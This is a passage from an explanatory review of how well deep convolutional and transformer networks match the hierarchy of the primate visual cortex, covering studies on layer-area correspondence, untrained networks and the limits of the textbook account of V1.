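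Higher accuracy probably does not in itself disrupt the order. CORnet-S is more accurate than InceptionV1 and scores almost as high as AlexNet. Nonaka and colleagues changed one part of AlexNet at a time. Adding skip connections or parallel branches lowered its score slightly, while enlarging the receptive fields in the last convolutional layer raised it. Comparisons of existing networks can mislead about the effect of depth. Deeper networks tended to score lower, but adding layers to a fixed design tended to raise the score.

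Nonaka and colleagues also found that more accurate networks predicted V4 and the higher visual cortex better, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.68. This is compatible with the low hierarchy scores, because a network can have layers that match every area well without those layers being in the same order as the areas. Brain-Score, a widely used ranking, does not measure this order because, as *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* explains, it averages a network's match to V4, to IT and to behaviour.

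### Does the match reveal how the brain is organised?

Researchers often infer from an ordered match that the brain computes its later representations from its earlier ones. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, tested the inference by separating three meanings of "hierarchy":

- In a compositional hierarchy, later areas require more processing steps.
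- In an entailment hierarchy, a model of a later area must contain what is needed to model the earlier ones.
- In an integration hierarchy, later areas have larger receptive fields.

The third expectation, complexity by combination, concerns the first two. Larger receptive fields alone would not satisfy it.

Researchers trained networks directly on fMRI responses from eight people, who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. One network used a single sequence of layers to predict V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. Another had four branches, one per area, which shared nothing. The two networks predicted brain responses about equally well, though the branched network did better for 68% of voxels in V4.

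Both networks learned larger receptive fields for later areas, but only the single-sequence network developed the other two kinds of hierarchy. In that network, the share of explained variance that depended on the lower half of the layers fell from about 60% in V1 to 30% in V4. In the branched network, it was about 75% for V1 to V3 and over 90% for V4, so the deeper layers contributed little to explaining V4.

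St-Yves and colleagues do not claim that the brain is wired like their branched network. Removing the network's V1 branch would leave the other branches unchanged, whereas inactivating V1 in an animal greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4. Their result shows that good predictions cannot establish whether the brain's visual system is serial or parallel. The result covers only V1 to V4, where a few layers may be enough to model every area. IT, where recognition is hardest, could be different.

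In a second challenge, *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) argues that two systems can vary together without playing the same role. Sexton and Love tested for a shared role by reversing the usual direction of prediction and using brain activity to drive the network. If V4 plays the same role as a middle layer, then recording V4 activity while a monkey looks at a car and inserting it into that layer through a linear mapping should make the network output "car". They ran this test on VGG-16 with recordings from two human fMRI studies and one macaque study.

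Activity from every area, even V1, worked best when inserted into a late layer. The standard method, applied to the same macaque data, still gave the usual order, with earlier areas matching earlier layers.

This asymmetry may partly come from the test, because an early layer contains a detailed description of the image that a modest number of voxels or electrodes cannot fully supply, while a late layer needs much less. Sexton and Love reply that a claim of correspondence requires data good enough to drive the layer, and that the network dampened added noise instead of amplifying it. They defend their standard of proof, but failing to drive an early layer is still weak evidence that V1 differs from it. The more informative result is that recordings from early areas contain enough information about an object's category to steer a late layer to the right answer.

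Sexton and Love attribute that information to feedback, and they checked the timing in the macaque recordings with Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal's future. V4 predicted IT first for overall firing, but IT predicted V4 first for the activity that could drive the network's decision, with prediction later running both ways. This fits an initial sweep up the hierarchy followed by category information flowing back down, although such prediction does not prove that one area causes the other's activity.

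### Networks that have not learned anything

An untrained network has the same layers, pooling and receptive fields as a trained one, so it shows how much of the match comes from architecture alone. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner compared dozens of wide networks with random weights to brain recordings from monkeys and humans. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, convolutional designs with particular changes of dimensionality came close to classic trained models in matching these recordings. Adrien's *AI: Some architectures are fundamentally close to the human brain* reports that the comparison also included transformers and fully connected networks.

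Kuhn et al. (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched for network architectures that match the brain. The networks they found had random weights but predicted brain activity better than trained classifiers, and their layers formed a clear hierarchy. Because the search selected for this match, the designs themselves contained information about the brain. The networks were untrained only in the sense that nobody adjusted their individual weights, which was also true of the thousands of small networks in the first search by Yamins and colleagues.

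Some claims for untrained networks have not held up under closer analysis. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* reported in April 2026 that a random network matched human V1 better than the same network trained on CIFAR-10. Its author revised the claim that November. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) found that the advantage came from a detail of representational similarity analysis. Without fitting any weights, this method measures how much the responses to each pair of images differ in the brain and in the network, usually as one minus the correlation between the responses to the two images, and then compares the two sets of differences.

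Voxels differ in their average responses, and this shared profile can hide what is specific to each image. Suppose one image changes three voxels' activity by (1, −2, 1) and another by (−1, 2, −1). These patterns are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. Adding a shared profile of (4, 0, −4) to both gives (5, −2, −3) and (3, 2, −5), which have a correlation of 0.68. The correlation now depends largely on how strongly each image drives the area as a whole, which in V1 follows the image's contrast.

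Removing the shared profile cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset of eight people, the untrained network led in none of 28 analyses under the standard normalisation, but it led by 0.116 when Leutenegger deliberately left the profile in. With ridge regression, the trained network led in both datasets. But a simple measure of brightness and contrast beat every network, so neither training nor architecture had produced a good model of V1 in this case.

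Training matters more for the order of the layers. In Nonaka's study, most networks had lower hierarchy scores with random weights. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks of one architecture trained on many different tasks. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V4 came later than the layer that best predicted V1. In the untrained network, and in those trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, the same layer was best for both areas. Receptive fields also grow across the layers of the untrained network, so their growth cannot explain the whole order.

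Convolution is not necessary for the match either. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) compares DINOv3 vision transformers with human fMRI and with magnetic recordings of brain activity. Networks that differ in architecture usually differ in training and data as well, so the study trained a family of transformers and varied these factors systematically. This design can identify what causes the match, which ranking published models cannot do.

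### How well does the hierarchy describe the cortex?

All these comparisons treat the cortex as the standard, but the textbook account of it is incomplete even for V1. In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that the standard models accounted for only about 15% of what V1 does under natural conditions. Their estimate reflected both the models' poor predictions of responses to natural scenes and the cells that experimenters seldom sample. The figure is a rough judgement, but Cadena's best model still left almost half of the explainable variance unexplained, in cells chosen for their reliable responses. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* starts from the observation that many V1 cells are neither simple nor complex.

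Some V1 cells seem to prefer patterns that the hierarchy places in later areas. In 2018 Shiming Tang and colleagues reported that many cells in the upper layers of macaque V1 responded more strongly to corners, curves and other complex patterns than to bars or gratings. Hubel and Wiesel had tested mainly slits, edges and bars, so they could easily have missed such preferences. If many V1 cells do prefer complex patterns, it is less surprising that the layer of VGG-19 that best matches V1 is the fifth.

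Even the division between simple and complex cells is uncertain. Physiologists usually classify a cell by showing it a striped pattern at different phases *φ* and fitting its response with *m* + *k* cos *φ*. The ratio *k*/*m* is high for a simple cell and close to zero for a complex one. In many samples the ratios form two clusters, but in 2002 Ferenc Mechler and Dario Ringach argued that a continuous range of cells could produce these clusters through effects such as the firing threshold. A cell fires only when its input exceeds a threshold, and the threshold changes the ratio. For example, an input of 3 + cos *φ* has a ratio of 1/3. Subtracting a threshold of 1 leaves 2 + cos *φ*, which has a ratio of 1/2, and subtracting a threshold of 2 leaves 1 + cos *φ*, which has a ratio of 1.

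Cadena and colleagues treated the distinction between simple and complex cells as a continuous axis. On their index, the 16% of cells they called simple scored above 0.3 and the 28% they called complex scored below 0.04, which leaves more than half in between. They calculated the index from a model of each cell, so it does not settle whether the cells form a continuum. If they do, the pooling that Hubel and Wiesel proposed could still occur, but to different degrees in different cells rather than as a separate stage.

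The direction of processing is also less simple than the diagrams suggest. *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* finds the usual match between successive layers and areas, but also reports that early visual cortex signals when a high-level property of an image is unexpected, which presumably requires feedback. Simple information also persists in IT, at the top of the hierarchy. According to *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, researchers can decode orientation from every stage of the macaque ventral stream, and the IT voxels that respond to orientation are not selective for complex objects. The top layers of networks contain similar units.

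Visual areas can be ranked in several ways, and the rankings disagree. Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen based the classic 1991 ranking on the cortical layers in which connections between areas begin and end. St-Yves and colleagues note that ranking areas by the fewest synapses between each area and the eye gives a much shallower hierarchy. Response times give another ranking, in which V3 comes before V2 despite having larger receptive fields.

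### A rough order, and two different mistakes

Defenders of the correspondence can accept most of this. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* points out that the order of layers in many networks still roughly matches the order of areas from the back of the brain to the front, in broad agreement with Felleman and Van Essen's ranking. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* again finds that V4 matches a middle layer best and IT a late one. The order has appeared in monkeys and people, in electrode recordings and fMRI, and in data from some critics of the correspondence. The regularity is real but coarse, and it provides little evidence about which computations produce it.

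The critics' results also point to two easily confused mistakes. One is applying a sound finding to the wrong system, which can happen even between animals. *MouseNet* (Shi, Tripp and colleagues, 2022) describes the mouse's visual system as shallower than the primate's, so a finding about mouse V1 may not hold for a monkey's. Correcting this mistake requires examining the system in question.

The other mistake is to apply an oversimplified finding, whatever the system. "V1 detects edges and passes them upwards" leaves out colour, complex patterns and feedback, so it would fail as a prediction about a monkey too. In this case, the description of the cortex needs correcting.

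V1 is the third stage of the biological pathway, and its cells do more than filter for edges. The first layer of VGG-19 works directly on pixels, so it is a mistake to expect that layer to match V1 best. The first layer's 31% contradicts that expectation, but the fifth layer's 51.6% is compatible with a real resemblance between the network and V1.
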